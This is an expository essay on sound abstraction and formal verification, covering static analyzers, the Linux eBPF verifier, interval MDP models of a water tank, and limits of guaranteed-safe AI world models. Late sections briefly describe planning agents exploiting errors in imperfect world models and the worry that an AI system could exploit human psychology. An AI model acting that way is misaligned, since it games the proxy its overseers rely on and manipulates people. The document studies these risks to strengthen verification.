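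Getting to zero false alarms took a lot of expert work. The first version, including its adaptation to the first family of programs, took three years. The second family was easier because the team could reuse many domains. For safety software for a European spacecraft, the team had to add a domain for quaternions, groups of four numbers that represent rotations. Astrée then analyzed the software's 14,000 lines in under an hour, again without false alarms. For any specification, there is a coarsest abstraction that is precise enough to prove it, but no algorithm can find it in general. A team that models power grids or waterworks should expect to design some of its notation by trial and error too.

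### The laws that a soundness proof needs

An analyzer is a large program and may itself contain errors. *A formally-verified C static analyzer* describes Verasco, which its developers proved sound with the proof assistant Coq. Verasco covers most of the 1999 C standard, but not recursion or dynamic memory allocation. It works with CompCert, a C compiler that also has a machine-checked proof, so Verasco's guarantees extend to the compiled code.

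Verasco combines several abstract domains, and its proof needs only three laws for the ordering and joins of each domain. The notation *a* ⊑ *b* means that the analyzer's comparison reports that *b* covers *a*.

- If *a* ⊑ *b*, then γ(*a*) is a subset of γ(*b*).
- The description "anything" covers every state.
- The join of two descriptions covers everything that either one covers.

Every transformer must also be sound, meaning its output covers all the results of the exact step. The proof does not use an abstraction map α, so it needs no Galois connection and no best descriptions. The join doesn't have to be the smallest cover, and the widening operator doesn't have to satisfy any laws. The comparison may miss that one set lies inside another, as long as it never reports a false inclusion.

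A loop shows why this is enough. The analyzer proposes a description D, by widening or any other method. It then checks that the starting states are in γ(D) and that running one round from D gives a description D′ with D′ ⊑ D. Because the transformer is sound, every state after one round lies in γ(D′) and so, by the first law, in γ(D). By induction, the program never leaves γ(D). If the widening is badly written, the analyzer may take too long or find a D too large to be useful, but the check will still reject a wrong D.

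Comparing interval tables cell by cell satisfies the first law, because narrowing an interval never enlarges the credal set. The comparison may miss a refinement, as it did with the two tables for A, but it never reports a false one.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

The Linux kernel lets users load small programs that run inside it, written in the *eBPF* instruction set. A faulty program could corrupt the whole system, so the kernel first checks each one with a static analyzer, the *eBPF verifier*. According to *BRF* (2023), the verifier goes through the instructions and tracks the type and range of values each register may hold. It uses this to reject programs that could access invalid memory, run forever or leak kernel data.

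The number of paths through a program can double at every branch. The verifier reduces the work by comparing states. Suppose it reaches instruction 40 with a register in the range [0, 100] and finds everything after that point safe. Another path later reaches the same instruction with the register in [10, 20]. The earlier state covers the new one, so the verifier skips the rest of that path. If it had checked [10, 20] first, it would still have to check [0, 100], because the first check wouldn't have covered the other values.

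Here the kernel's verifier transfers a safety proof to a refined description before the program is loaded. This requires a trustworthy comparison but no join. The verifier can also ignore registers the remaining instructions never read, just as a proof about a policy can ignore entries the policy never uses.

The method is only as reliable as the ranges. Besides intervals, the verifier uses *tristate numbers*, in which each bit is 0, 1 or unknown. For example, 01?0 stands for 4 (0100) and 6 (0110). *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that Vishwanathan and colleagues formally specified this domain in 2022, with proofs of soundness and optimality, and that the kernel has adopted part of their work. The domain does have best abstractions, because for any set we can keep the bits on which all members agree and mark the others as unknown.

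Code can be wrong even when the mathematics behind it is correct. In *Verifying the Verifier* (2023), Vishwanathan and colleagues automatically translated the C code for range analysis in 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, into logical formulas and checked them with a solver. Some older versions had unsound operations, meaning that the computed range left out values the register could hold. Such an error can lead the verifier to accept a program that accesses memory out of bounds. The researchers proved the range analysis in version 5.19 sound.

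Part of that result depends on the verifier's reduction step, because some operations were sound only for input descriptions that had already gone through it. A later change to the reduction could therefore make an operation unsound even if nobody had edited it. This is a good reason to run such checks automatically on every release, especially as the verifier changes a great deal between releases. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, there is still no proof for the verifier as a whole.

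More recent work deals with descriptions that contradict each other. The interval domain may give a register the range [5, 6] while the register's tristate number ends in 00, which allows only multiples of 4. Each description is possible by itself, but no number fits both. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) is about recognizing such cases. It cites a 2025 report of a kernel warning that a register's bounds had failed the verifier's consistency check.

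If both domains are sound, an empty intersection proves that no execution can follow the path, so the verifier can safely drop it. Incompatible forecasts of overflow don't justify the same step, because they don't come with a proof that they include what actually happens.

The verifier also rejects some safe programs, because its descriptions treat registers separately. *Keel* (2026) discusses frameworks that let the user supply a proof when the built-in analysis is too coarse. The kernel then only has to check the proof, and the built-in analysis still handles ordinary cases. This division of work would also suit world models, but the checker has to be sound. *Keel* reports proof steps for which a checker read the premises and then accepted the user's conclusion without verifying it, and responds with a proof checker that is itself verified.

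### Analyzers written with AI

Writing abstract transformers by hand takes so long that compilers still lack many of them. Peng and colleagues count 1,713 special instructions in the compiler framework LLVM for one common type of processor, and only 30 of them have a transformer. For the others, LLVM returns "anything". Unsound transformers have also caused both LLVM and the compiler GCC to produce incorrect programs.

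Peng and colleagues generate transformers by making random changes to candidate programs and keeping those that score better. A solver then proves each accepted transformer sound. One small program is seldom precise on every input, so they search for several that make up for each other's imprecision and intersect their outputs. The intersection is sound because each program's output covers all the true results. With a handwritten operator to exchange information between domains, the generated transformers were more precise than LLVM's on 22 of 47 operations. World models could be built in the same way. A modeller would start by allowing any outcome for each state and action, and each contributor could add a separately justified constraint.

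Language models can replace random search. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses them to generate the abstract transformers that neural network verifiers need for the functions inside a network. A solver either proves a candidate sound for every input description or returns a counterexample. The method scores unsound candidates by how badly they violate soundness and includes the best one, with its counterexample, in the next prompt.

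Four models from 2024 and 2025 were used to try to generate a transformer for the HardSigmoid function, which had no generally sound transformer of this type. GPT-5 succeeded without any counterexamples, while Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed many rounds of feedback. Gu and colleagues prove that the search ends after finitely many successful improvements, but no theorem guarantees that a language model will produce the next improvement, so they limit the number of attempts. A failed search wastes time but does not make the analyzer unsound.

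The solver couldn't handle three smooth functions, GELU, ELU and Sigmoid, so the researchers checked those transformers by hand. ELU returns *x* for positive inputs and e^*x* − 1 for negative ones. If the input may be positive or negative, GPT-5's transformer uses the line *y* = *x* as the lower bound and the line through the curve's endpoints as the upper bound. Both bounds hold because the curve is convex and *y* = *x* is its tangent at 0. This kind of argument is easy to follow, but it is not machine-checked, and mistakes would be more likely with more complicated functions.

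*Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026) divides the work differently. A *borrow checker* is the part of a Rust compiler that controls how a program shares and modifies memory. The researchers wrote theirs by hand as a 4,369-line abstract interpreter, along with the definitions, the theorem statements and a paper proof of about 100 pages. AI tools helped them work out the details, and the generated soundness proof has 16,965 lines in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). Rocq checks those lines, so a reviewer can concentrate on whether the definitions and theorems state what they should.

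The danger is greater when a language model writes the description of the system. *Evident*, the tool in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), uses a sound analyzer to filter out false alarms about code in the Linux kernel. The analyzer can't process the whole kernel, so a language model writes a *harness*, a small program that contains the suspicious code and imitates its surroundings. If the harness leaves out an input or a path that matters, the analyzer correctly proves that the harness has no error, even though the real code has one.

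Evident therefore checks the harness against the data flow that the original bug detector reported, and sends the harness back for revision if it could exclude the runs that trigger the error. The researchers tested the tool on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. When they relaxed the restrictions on the harness or let the language model make the final decision, the tool dismissed some real bugs.

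A world model written by AI has the same weakness as a harness, because proofs about it don't apply to possibilities it leaves out. A harness can be compared with the original code, but a model of a waterworks often has no such code to be compared with. A solver can therefore confirm that an AI-written model refines or covers another model, but not that it covers the waterworks.

### Rules for a world-model library

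These analyzers suggest that a software library for credal sets doesn't have to guarantee much. In the following table, a model is sound if it includes everything that can really happen.

| Operation | What must hold | What the library can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether B refines A | Every "yes" is correct | A "yes" in every case where B refines A |
| Join of A and B | It includes everything that A or B allows | Being the smallest such set |
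| Merge of A and B | It includes everything that both A and B allow | Excluding everything that A or B rules out |
| Search for an invariant | The result passes a separate check | Any law for widening |

The library should record which comparisons have succeeded. If the test confirms that B refines A and that C refines B, then C refines A, even if the test fails to confirm this when comparing C with A directly.

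The library also has to keep the original models after a merge. If it rounds the merged model outward, as in the table for rain and pump failure, proofs from the original models may not carry over. But if the first model is sound, its limit of 0.5 on the probability of rain still holds in the real world. The library can keep using that limit as long as it stores the proof with the first model and not with the merged table.

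## Applying the order to probabilistic control models

A guarantee about a robot or a power grid usually involves continuous quantities as well as probabilities. When a sceptic objected in an online discussion that the state space of a realistic world model would be too large to check, Dalrymple pointed to "interval MDP abstraction". Control engineers use this method to replace a continuous random system with an interval Markov decision process, which a computer can analyse. It is the closest existing practice to what guaranteed-safe AI needs.

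### From a continuous tank to a finite model

Suppose a tank overflows when its level reaches 5 metres, and a controller chooses between two pump settings every hour. With the slow setting, the level changes by a random amount spread evenly between −1 and +1 metre. With the fast setting, the change lies between −1.5 and +0.5 metres. The level can take infinitely many values, so the modeller divides the range into one-metre cells and treats each cell as a single state.

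The modeller then bounds the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell under each setting, because this probability depends on the exact water level within the cell. With the fast setting, a tank at 4.2 metres cannot rise above 4.7 metres within the hour, so it cannot overflow. From just below 5 metres, a quarter of the possible changes lead to overflow. The interval for overflow from the cell between 4 and 5 metres is therefore [0, 0.25].

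*Robust value iteration* computes the worst-case harm. It uses the recursion from the proof of the transfer theorem, with a choice of action added:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = minₐ maxₚ Σ p(t) Vₖ(t),

where Vₖ(s) is again the highest probability of harm within k steps from cell s, and p ranges over all distributions that the intervals allow for that cell and action a.

The inner maximum is easy to compute by hand. We first give each next cell the lowest probability its interval allows. Then we distribute the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous cell and raising each one to its upper limit until no probability is left.

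After one hour, V₁ is 0.25 for the top cell, using the fast setting, and 0 for the cells below it. The next step for the top cell with the fast setting is:

| Next level | Interval | V₁ | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow | [0, 0.25] | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4–5 m | [0.25, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3–4 m | [0.25, 0.5] | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2–3 m | [0, 0.25] | 0 | 0 |

The lower ends add up to 0.5. Of the other 0.5, 0.25 goes to overflow and the rest goes to the top cell. The fast setting therefore gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The slow setting gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so the controller chooses the fast one, and V₂ is 0.375.

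For every level in a cell, the probabilities of moving to each of the next cells lie within the cell's intervals. The continuous tank therefore refines the interval model, so the limit of 0.375 also applies to the tank. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, prove the corresponding theorem for a large class of systems. They count a whole cell as harmful even if only part of it overlaps the harmful region.

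The true two-hour risk with the fast setting is at most about 0.281. The interval model's bound is higher because the model doesn't record where in the top cell the water level is after the first hour, so it allows the level to be just below 5 metres again.

A finer grid reduces this error. If we split the top cell at 4.5 metres, the two-hour bound falls to 0.3125 for the upper half and 0.0625 for the lower half. The bound for the cell between 3 and 4 metres also falls, from 0.0625 to 0, although we haven't split that cell. From there, the fast setting can bring the water no higher than the lower half of the top cell, from which it cannot overflow in the following hour.

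Splitting every cell would be wasteful, so tools start with a coarse grid and refine it selectively. A simple rule is to compute lower and upper bounds on the risk and split the cells where the bounds differ most. However, a wide gap in one cell may come from imprecision in another, so *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) selects the cells that, if split, could most reduce uncertainty about whether the system meets the specification. *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) also targets cells that cause much of the uncertainty about how to control other cells.

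Vₖ covers only the first k steps. If the tank runs indefinitely, Vₖ rises towards the total risk as k grows, so a program that stops early underestimates that risk. The developer can avoid this by checking whether the computed values, raised slightly if necessary, form a supermartingale certificate, which gives an upper bound on the risk for all time. Tools that prove a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal can safely stop early, because their values rise towards the true probability from below.

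### When a finer grid gives a worse bound

Finer grids usually improve a bound, but they can make it worse. Suppose a cell contains two water levels, x and y, and the next state is either t, which is harmful, or r, which is not. From either level, t and r each have probability 0.5, so the interval model gives harm a probability of exactly 0.5.

Now the modeller splits t into t₁ and t₂, and r into r₁ and r₂, without splitting the cell that contains x and y:

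| Next cell | From x | From y | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 0.5 | 0 | [0, 0.5] |
| t₂ | 0 | 0.5 | [0, 0.5] |
| r₁ | 0.5 | 0 | [0, 0.5] |
| r₂ | 0 | 0.5 | [0, 0.5] |

These intervals allow t₁ and t₂ to have probability 0.5 each, so the upper bound on harm rises from 0.5 to 1. Both models are sound, but the one with more cells doesn't refine the other. A developer could prove a limit of 0.6 on harm from the coarse grid but not from the fine one.

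The remedy is to keep the coarse constraint, that t₁ and t₂ together have probability 0.5, alongside the new intervals. The result is the merge of the two models, so every limit proved from either still holds. As with rain and pump failure, a table with one interval per cell cannot express the merged model. Splitting the starting cell to separate x and y would also work here, but in a continuous system every new cell still contains many levels.

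Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, describe a similar loss in a system with six cells in a row. They divide the random noise into five equally likely parts. From the first cell, the first part of the noise leads to cell 1 or 2, the second part to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 5 or 6. No part leads to a single cell for certain, so every interval has a lower bound of 0. The intervals therefore allow cells 5 and 6 to both have probability 0, although the fifth part of the noise always leads to one of them.

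Gracia and Lahijanian first add constraints on groups of cells, such as a total of at least 1/5 for cells 5 and 6. These constraints tighten the bounds, but they require linear programming at each update. On a three-dimensional model of a steered vehicle with 27,001 states, the computation exceeded their six-hour limit when they divided the noise into 65 parts or more.

They get better results by dropping the intervals. For each part c of the noise, their *set-valued* model stores its probability P(c) and the set q(c) of cells it might lead to. The worst case for harm is then

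Σ P(c) × (the highest Vₖ(t) among the cells t in q(c)),

with the sum running over all parts of the noise. This needs no linear programming, only a search through short lists. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and the same division of the noise, the set-valued model is at least as precise as any model with intervals for cells and groups of cells.

With this notation, splitting cells always gives a refinement, as long as the program that computes where a cell can lead never returns a larger region for a smaller cell. A smaller starting cell cannot lead anywhere that the larger one couldn't, and every small cell on a new list lies inside a large cell on the old list. So if we add up the probabilities of the pieces, the new model allows only distributions that the old model allowed. In the example with x and y, if the same half of the noise leads to t from both levels, the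 model records a probability of 0.5 for "t₁ or t₂", and the bound on harm stays at 0.5.

In Gracia and Lahijanian's experiments with a two-dimensional vehicle, increasing the number of states from 2,026 to 3,601 left the average gap between the bounds unchanged at 0.064 for the ordinary interval model but reduced it from 0.033 to 0.027 for the set-valued model. The finer grid had 60 cells per side instead of 45, so it did not subdivide the old cells, and neither model was guaranteed to improve.

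Moving the boundaries between cells can make a bound worse even without intervals. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) gives an example with two timers. Timer x expires between times 3 and 4, and timer y between 0 and 4. If we divide y's range at 2, the upper half overlaps x's range, so the model allows x to expire first with probability 1/2. If the pieces instead include [1, 3] and [3, 4], both touch x's range, and the probability rises to 3/4. The new division drops the old boundary at 2. The researchers suspect that results would improve steadily if boundaries were only added. They also conjecture that the error vanishes as the pieces shrink, but have no proof yet.

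### What the method has handled so far

Memory is often the tightest limit. An ordinary interval model stores two numbers for every combination of starting cell, action and next cell. With κ cells along each of n dimensions, that is 2κ²ⁿ numbers per action. Mathiesen and colleagues calculate that a seven-dimensional system with eight cells per dimension would need about 70 terabytes.

They reduced this to 2.3 gigabytes by storing intervals for each dimension separately, which takes about 2nκⁿ⁺¹ numbers per action. This works if the random disturbances in different dimensions are independent, because the probability of moving to a given cell is then the product of one probability per dimension.

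The smaller model is also more precise. Suppose two tanks each independently end the hour high with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise end it low. The probability that both end at the same level is at most 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Multiplying the bounds gives the interval [0.16, 0.36] for each of the four combinations. These intervals allow 0.36 for "both high" and 0.32 for "both low", so the probability of ending at the same level can reach 0.68.

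Finding the exact worst case over such products is hard in many dimensions, so Mathiesen and colleagues treat one dimension at a time. Their calculation lets the second tank's probability depend on how the first tank ended, which gives a bound of 0.6 in this example. This is above the true maximum of 0.52 but tighter than 0.68. They prove that their method is always sound and never worse than multiplying the bounds.

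Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, build the same kind of model from data when the system's equations are unknown. They need an upper limit on how much a small change in the current state can change the next one. They use this limit to widen each observed next state into a box that covers where the system could have gone from anywhere in the cell under the same noise. Along each dimension, they count how many boxes lie inside each interval and how many touch it. Standard statistical bounds then turn these counts into probability intervals.

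The following table gives results from the three groups. The guaranteed probability is a lower limit on the probability of success. The vehicle and the robot succeed if they reach a goal, and the other two systems succeed if they stay safe. The values for the robot and the vehicle come from one starting point and from 100 sampled starting cells. The other values are averages over all possible starting cells.

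| System | Dimensions | States | Guaranteed probability | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered vehicle, set-valued model | 3 | 27,001 | 0.707 | 28 minutes | Gracia and Lahijanian |
| Robot with unknown dynamics | 4 | 810,000 | 0.868 | 2 hours 17 minutes, to build the model | Nazeri and colleagues |
| Linear system | 7 | 2,097,152 | 0.952 | 3 hours 53 minutes | Mathiesen and colleagues |
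| Pole balanced on a cart, neural network model | 4 | 192,000 | 0.004 | 13 minutes | Mathiesen and colleagues |

The number of dimensions is a poor guide to difficulty. The seven-dimensional system is linear, and eight cells per dimension were enough for a strong guarantee. The neural network model has only four dimensions, but its guarantee is almost worthless. For the steered vehicle, about 91% of simulated runs succeeded, so much of the gap between the guaranteed probability of success and 1 comes from the method. An ordinary interval model with the same cells guaranteed a probability of only 0.479.

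For the robot's result, Nazeri and colleagues used 25,000 samples for each of nine actions in each of 810,000 cells, or about 182 billion in total. They could generate these by simulation, but nobody could collect that many from a real waterworks. With 1,000 samples per cell and action, the guarantee fell from 0.868 to 0.50.

The guarantee also holds only with 95% confidence, because there is a chance of up to 5% that unrepresentative data produced an unsound model. Data alone can't show that a transition is impossible, so the upper end of every probability interval stays above 0. For a tank that must run forever, the model would then allow a small chance of overflow every hour, so the worst-case probability that the tank eventually overflows would be 1.

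Independence is also a strong assumption. If it fails, as it did for rain and pump failure when storms cut the power, the bounds are unsound no matter how fine the grid is. Mathiesen and colleagues can represent some dependence by mixing several such models, for example one for stormy hours and one for calm hours, but the modeller has to know that the dependence exists.

### Bounds for probabilistic programs

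A modeller can also write a world model as a *probabilistic program*, which draws random values and discards runs that contradict the observations. The distribution over the remaining runs is the *posterior*. Sampling can estimate it but gives no guaranteed bounds, and exact calculation is difficult if the program has a loop that may run any number of times.

Suppose on each day a tank overflows with probability 0.1, a sensor gives a false alarm with probability 0.4, and otherwise nothing happens. A program repeats this until the first overflow. An engineer knows no false alarm came before the overflow and wants the probability that the overflow happened on the first day.

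An overflow on day n with no earlier false alarm has probability 0.1 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹. Over the first five days, these probabilities sum to 0.19375. With probability 0.5⁵ = 0.03125, nothing has happened and the program is still running. Each of those runs may later end in an overflow that fits the record, or the program may discard it. The total probability of runs that fit the record is therefore between 0.19375 and 0.225, so the answer is between 0.1/0.225 ≈ 0.444 and 0.1/0.19375 ≈ 0.516. After ten days the bounds are 0.498 and 0.5005, and the exact answer is 0.5.

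Each extra round of the loop gives an interval inside the previous one, much as each partial function in Scott's treatment of the factorial refined the one before. The developer can stop at any time and still have a sound answer. But these bounds don't limit the average number of days until the overflow, since the undecided runs might last for a million days. To bound the average, one also has to prove that long runs become improbable fast enough.

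Researchers have built general methods for computing such bounds. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) covers "universal" languages, in which a program can make an unlimited number of random draws. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) focuses on loops.

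### The dispute over scaling

Dalrymple's critic doubted that model checking could work for a realistic world model even in principle. Some existing tools build a finite model by computing a neural network's action in each state. If the state space is huge, the developer either runs out of time and leaves some states unchecked, or groups states together and relies on the grouping being good.

Dalrymple agreed that developers would have to group states, expected AI to learn most of the groupings, and accepted that tighter bounds take more computing time. The disagreement was about the effect of a poor grouping. Dalrymple held that a finite calculation can produce a sound bound for a model with infinitely many states. If the bound is too loose to justify using the AI system, developers keep the system confined, and the project fails without causing a disaster.

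The results for interval models support Dalrymple on this point. The guarantee of 0.004 for the pole on the cart is correct but useless. A developer who required 0.95 would reject that controller, as well as the building temperature controller, for which Mathiesen and colleagues' bound is 0.263. Such loose bounds are safe only if developers withhold systems they can't prove safe, and a method that rejects nearly everything gives them a reason to stop using it.

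The critic's doubts about size also remain justified for power grids, because a regional grid has thousands of variables. With ten cells per dimension, an ordinary interval model in seven dimensions needs 2 × 10¹⁴ numbers per action. Storing each dimension separately avoids this, but a model in twelve dimensions still needs about that many.

Solution time also grows quickly with dimension. Mathiesen and colleagues needed 6 minutes to solve a six-dimensional system and almost 4 hours for a seven-dimensional one, about 39 times as long. At that rate, an eight-dimensional system would take around six days. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) presents software that speeds up value iteration by running it on graphics processors, but each added dimension still multiplies the work.

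Dalrymple did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well either, and proposed using AI to search for proof certificates that don't have to rely on a single grid. This could help because checking a formula like the tank certificate V(s) = 2ˢ⁻¹⁰ algebraically takes no longer for a tank with a million levels than for one with ten, whereas value iteration has to compute a number for each level. As with abstract transformers, AI could propose the formulas and a checker could reject the wrong ones.

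None of the experiments in the table tested this idea. Gracia and Lahijanian also note that certificate methods have tended to give looser bounds than grids, and that many work only for a fixed number of steps. Better search may find tighter certificates, but some systems may have no simple formula that is tight enough. Dalrymple regarded a good framework for composing world models as the hard part. Such a framework would make it possible to break a proof about a large system into proofs about many small ones. Contracts between components are one way to do this if each component depends on only a few variables.

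A system can also have a huge input without having a huge state. Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, verify a simulated vehicle that steers by passing camera images to a neural network. There are far too many possible images to cover with a grid, but the vehicle's state is just its position in three dimensions. For a region of positions, they compute an *interval image*, which gives a range of colours for each pixel and covers every image the camera could take from that region. They then work out which directions the network might choose.

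If a possible path hits an obstacle, the method traces the collision back to the positions where the path could have started. It splits this region only if the network might choose different directions within it. The method could check scenes with tens of thousands of edges. The model has no probabilities, and the proof covers only the simulated scene. However, the whole space does not have to be divided in advance, and the number of regions depends on how often the network's choice is unclear.

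## Checking what the proof still assumes about the software and the world

Even if a developer has proved that the tank overflows with probability at most 0.05 a day, and every comparison and merge behind the proof was correct, the tank may still overflow more often. The pump's software may not compute what the proof assumes, or the river may rise in a way that the model rules out. An ordering of models can't reveal either problem, because it only compares models with each other.

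### Exceptions that analyzers make on purpose

A static analysis is sound relative to a written *semantics*, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does. Verasco has a machine-checked proof of soundness, but most analyzers don't, and their designers deliberately leave out some behaviour. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool without such deliberate omissions.

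One example is `eval`, a JavaScript instruction that runs text as code. The text may come from anywhere, so a sound analyzer would have to assume it can do anything. Most of the analyzer's later conclusions would then be useless, and the analysis might become too large to finish. Designers therefore commonly treat `eval` as if it did nothing, unless the analyzer can work out the text in advance. They make similar exceptions for reflection in Java, which lets a running program choose a class by name.

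Livshits and colleagues call an analysis *soundy* if it over-approximates most of a language but deliberately leaves out a few features that experts know about. They defend this for code editors and bug finders, whose users can tolerate a missed case. They also ask researchers to state the exceptions and measure their effects. An analysis that is "sound except for `eval`" guarantees little if nearly every large JavaScript program uses `eval`.

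*An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* (2015) examined Clousot, an analyzer for Microsoft's .NET platform, on code from six open-source projects. Clousot analyzed 33% of the methods (named procedures) soundly and made unsound assumptions in the rest. Test runs violated those assumptions in 2–26% of the remaining methods. The researchers inspected these by hand and found no errors that Clousot had missed because of its assumptions.

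Analyzers for Android apps did much worse. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) ran 13 of them on 1,000 apps. Each analyzer builds a *call graph*, a map of which methods can call which. They also ran each app on random inputs for five minutes and recorded which methods executed. On average, the analyzers' graphs lacked 61% of these methods. One common reason is that an app hands a task to the Android framework, which then calls one of the app's own methods. That call isn't in the app's code, so an analyzer that reads only the app misses it.

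The more precise call graphs in this study also tended to miss more of the calls that really happen. A graph that allows fewer calls ranks higher in the information order, even if it wrongly rules some out.

Analyzers could at least warn their users about such gaps. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*, built a system in which an AI agent examines a call that an analyzer missed and suggests why. The system accepts the explanation only if three pieces of evidence agree:

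- A detector finds the suspected pattern in the running program.
- A small test program reproduces the missed call.
- A warning inserted at the suspected place in the analyzer's code appears when the analyzer processes the pattern.

On previously unseen programs, the collected warnings flagged 74–92% of the unsoundness. World-model software could similarly print a warning whenever a proof relies on the modeller having left something out for convenience.

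### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes abstract interpretation as the most popular framework for analysing realistic neural networks efficiently. Most neural-network verifiers assume that the network computes with real numbers, but computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of almost every operation.

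*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use. SoftSign divides *x* by |*x*| + 1, and in real arithmetic its value never falls as *x* rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994 because the computer rounds the denominator up. A proof that a pump never slows down as the water rises could fail for this reason.

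One way to avoid the problem is to verify the network's actual code. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% and an incorrect one for 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) had more success with a specialised method. Suppose an image classifier gives "3" a score of 8.1 and the runner-up, "5", a score of 7.0, a margin of 1.1. If small changes to the image can reduce the margin by at most 0.9, the answer stays "3", and a certifier that assumes real arithmetic accepts the image. Murray's certifier also subtracts a bound on the rounding errors. If that bound is 0.25, the total possible loss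 is 1.15, which is more than the margin, so Murray's certifier rejects the image.

The following table shows how many test examples Murray's method could certify for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray tightened the rounding bound using measurements from a 64-bit run.

| Test set | Assuming real arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
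| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (handwritten characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The effect of allowing for rounding depends heavily on the task. The networks for EMNIST-ByClass and CIFAR-10 have the same architecture, but it lowers the result by 1.2 percentage points on one and 27.2 on the other. In 64-bit arithmetic the result doesn't drop, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method can't certify any example. This is a serious limitation because much AI hardware uses 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

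For ordinarily trained networks, Murray found no false certificates among the test images at the usual perturbation sizes, even with a certifier that assumed real arithmetic, because the rounding errors happened to be small. These errors can be large in a network that someone has tampered with, and such a certifier can't detect them. Well-known verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou also assume real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations.

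Murray's theory has a machine-checked proof, but the certifier that produced these results is a separate Python program with no such proof, so a reviewer still has to trust it.

### Software has a definition and the world has none

Murray could close the gap because a public standard, IEEE 754, defines the result of each basic floating-point operation. If a proof about software uses the wrong semantics, someone can write down the correct semantics and prove the claim again. This works down to the hardware, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of chips.

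The condition for a sound abstraction compares the coarse dynamics *g* with the detailed dynamics *f*. For a program, the language definition supplies *f*. No document does this for a waterworks, where *f* would have to describe the river, the pump and the staff, and anything a modeller writes down for it is just another model. Proofs can link a coarse model to more detailed ones, but they can't compare the most detailed model with reality. The claim that this model covers reality needs evidence from measurement and experience.

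Physics comes closest to a definition of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that our best theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. They accept that verifying world models against physical law would take an immense amount of computation. The laws themselves would still rest on experiments and wouldn't determine how worn the pump's bearings are today. For epidemics, the climate and other scientific subjects, ARIA's 2026 thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

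A model's record of good predictions is useful evidence of safety but doesn't prove it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) notes that a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without capturing how the risk changes when visibility deteriorates. Models built for prediction also often leave out the assumptions and operating limits that a safety claim depends on.

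Optimisation makes errors in a model more dangerous. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) discusses agents that find behaviour that works well in the model but badly in reality. Suppose a planner compares 10,000 pump schedules, and the model wrongly predicts that ten of them are perfectly safe. The model is accurate for 99.9% of the schedules, but a planner that minimises predicted risk will probably choose one of those ten.

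### Can a model cover human behaviour?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the guaranteed-safe approach still leaves developers having to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the approach with the methods structural engineers use to model forces and estimate tolerances. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world, over short periods.

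People are the hardest case to model. In an online discussion, one critic asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. A model that allows people any response to a message includes the possibility that they switch off the alarms, and ruling that out requires a claim about persuasion that nobody knows how to establish.

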